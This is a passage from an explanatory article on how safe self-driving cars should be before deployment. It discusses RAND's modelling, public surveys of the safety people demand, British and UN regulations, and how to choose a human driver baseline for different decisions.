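Much of the practical case for a low safety standard comes from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND study that modelled American road deaths under different policies. One policy allowed self-driving cars to be sold once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that the model covered 500 scenarios, which varied how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved.

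Deploying self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long term, and in nearly every scenario over the short term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Waiting for safer self-driving cars can lead to more deaths. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and self-driving cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. Waiting ten years for the better cars would mean 4,000 deaths that the early cars would have prevented. If the early cars would have become just as good in those ten years, waiting would have no benefit. RAND's researchers expect cars to improve faster if they are already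 on the road.

The argument is weaker if early crashes turn the public against the technology. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to end whole programmes, one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian and the other in 2023 involving Cruise in San Francisco. A policy that led to more such crashes could delay the better cars it was meant to bring sooner.

A regulator would also struggle to confirm that a car was 10% safer, since even a 20% improvement in the death rate takes billions of miles to detect. A regulator could detect the difference much sooner from injury crashes, but the cars would still have to drive a great many miles on public roads first.

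By 2026 Waymo's cars were in at least 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though a reduction that large had not yet been shown for deaths. RAND's question now matters mainly for Waymo's competitors. If a new fleet were 10% safer than human drivers, its passengers would be in about five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's. Human drivers are therefore no longer the only relevant baseline in a city that already has a much safer fleet.

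### What the public asks for

Most people say they want a self-driving car that drives better than they do, and most think they drive well. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed 504 American drivers online. Goodall reports that 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, although only half of all drivers can be. The median respondent placed themselves at the 74th percentile for safety and wanted a self-driving car to be 8.7 percentile points higher before it was allowed on public streets. Two-thirds wanted it to be safer than themselves, and most also wanted this before they would ride in or buy one.

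Nees asked for percentiles because people find tiny crash rates hard to interpret, but percentiles can be hard to interpret too. Goodall imagines drivers who are at the 40th percentile, believe they are at the 70th, and ask for a car at the 90th. They might want a car at the true 90th percentile, or just one 20 points better than themselves, which would be at the 60th.

The insurers' model described earlier can roughly convert these answers into claim rates. A driver at about the 83rd percentile, where the median answers point, would have roughly 60% fewer claims a year than average if the model's shape parameter is 2, and 80% fewer if it is 1. Waymo's 88% reduction in property damage claims would meet that standard. Goodall interprets the survey to mean that most people want a car in the 95th to 99th percentile. A driver at the 95th would have 80% to 95% fewer claims than average, so Waymo's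 cars might not be good enough for those people.

According to Goodall's summary, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept from cars. Some answered for human-driven cars and others for self-driving ones. Half of each group accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers but only 0.028 for self-driving cars, about one-seventh of that rate.

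These numbers are less reliable because the survey's instructions gave the American death rate as the equivalent of 0.27 per 100 million miles, about a quarter of the true figure of 1.13. The death rate respondents wanted for self-driving cars was 90% below the rate they were given and 98% below the true one. The finding that people want a stricter standard for self-driving cars than for human drivers is probably more reliable than either percentage, because both groups read the same instructions. The survey also covered only one Chinese city, and attitudes may differ elsewhere.

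Newer British research has relied less on numbers. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes six workshops on whether self-driving cars should drive as well as a "careful and competent" human. Participants moderately supported this standard, and more so once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash rates. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

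A survey by the British consultancy DG Cities found that requiring self-driving cars to be more than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for them, even though safety was not a priority for many respondents. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports a survey in which British people were the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car and feared job losses most. A safer car may therefore not be enough to gain their support.

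### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both kinds of baseline. The self-driving cars the government authorises must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. "Careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for safe human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

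Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident
- safer overall than the average driver.

All respondents wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The strictest option would probably rule out even Waymo, whose cars had nine property damage liability claims in 25.3 million miles.

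The government's draft guidance, published in June 2026, has ten principles but no target crash rate. The Department for Transport says early British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, and that some police forces have had problems recording crashes, which makes local comparisons unreliable. It adds that crash counts are available only after the decision to authorise a car. Officials would instead judge behaviour, such as how a car handles hazards and other road users, and monitor the fleet's safety every year.

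Under the draft, any data on human drivers should come from comparable places and from people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. This standard is close to Goodall's model driver combined with a matched baseline. The draft also aims to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

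UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, comes closer to setting a numerical standard. Its guidance models a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, such as a car cutting in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The model helps determine which crashes the automated system should have avoided. Like Waymo's NIEON, it describes a driver's response to a particular danger and gives no crash rate per mile. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is developing ways to assess these systems, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

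In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. Manufacturers must support that claim with test results and an audited safety management system. They must also keep monitoring the cars on the road (UN News, 2026).

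The United States has no equivalent standard yet. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with objective tests so that manufacturers know for certain whether a car passes. The agency aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, and had scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026. Such tests could catch the school bus and construction zone failures that a crash rate misses, but they would not measure how often a car crashes per mile.

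### Matching the baseline to the question

The human baseline should describe what would happen without the self-driving car, which depends on the decision being made. The rider's figure in the table is an estimate for a driver who crashes a third to a half less often than average.

| Question | Human baseline that answers it | Figure available now |
|---|---|---|
| Public health: do the cars reduce injuries in a city? | All the drivers they replace, on the same streets and at the same hours | 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's five areas |
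| Rider: is it safer than driving myself? | The rider's own driving on that trip | About 1.9 to 2.5 injury crashes per million miles for a careful driver |
| Regulator: may the car go on the road? | A careful, competent and unimpaired driver in comparable places, with separate checks for each group of road users | No legal figure; a third to a half below the average crash rate is a rough guide |
| Insurer: what should cover cost? | Drivers with the same type of cover in the same area, until the fleet has enough claims of its own | 3.08 property damage and 1.04 bodily injury liability claims per million miles |

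A fleet that crashes 20% less often than average would reduce crashes in the city if a typical mix of drivers switched to it, but a careful driver would be safer driving themselves. A regulator applying the careful-driver standard should reject the fleet, if the regulator could measure the difference. An insurer could cover the fleet and charge up to 20% less for expected claims, provided that the number of claims fell in proportion to crashes and the average claim cost no more.
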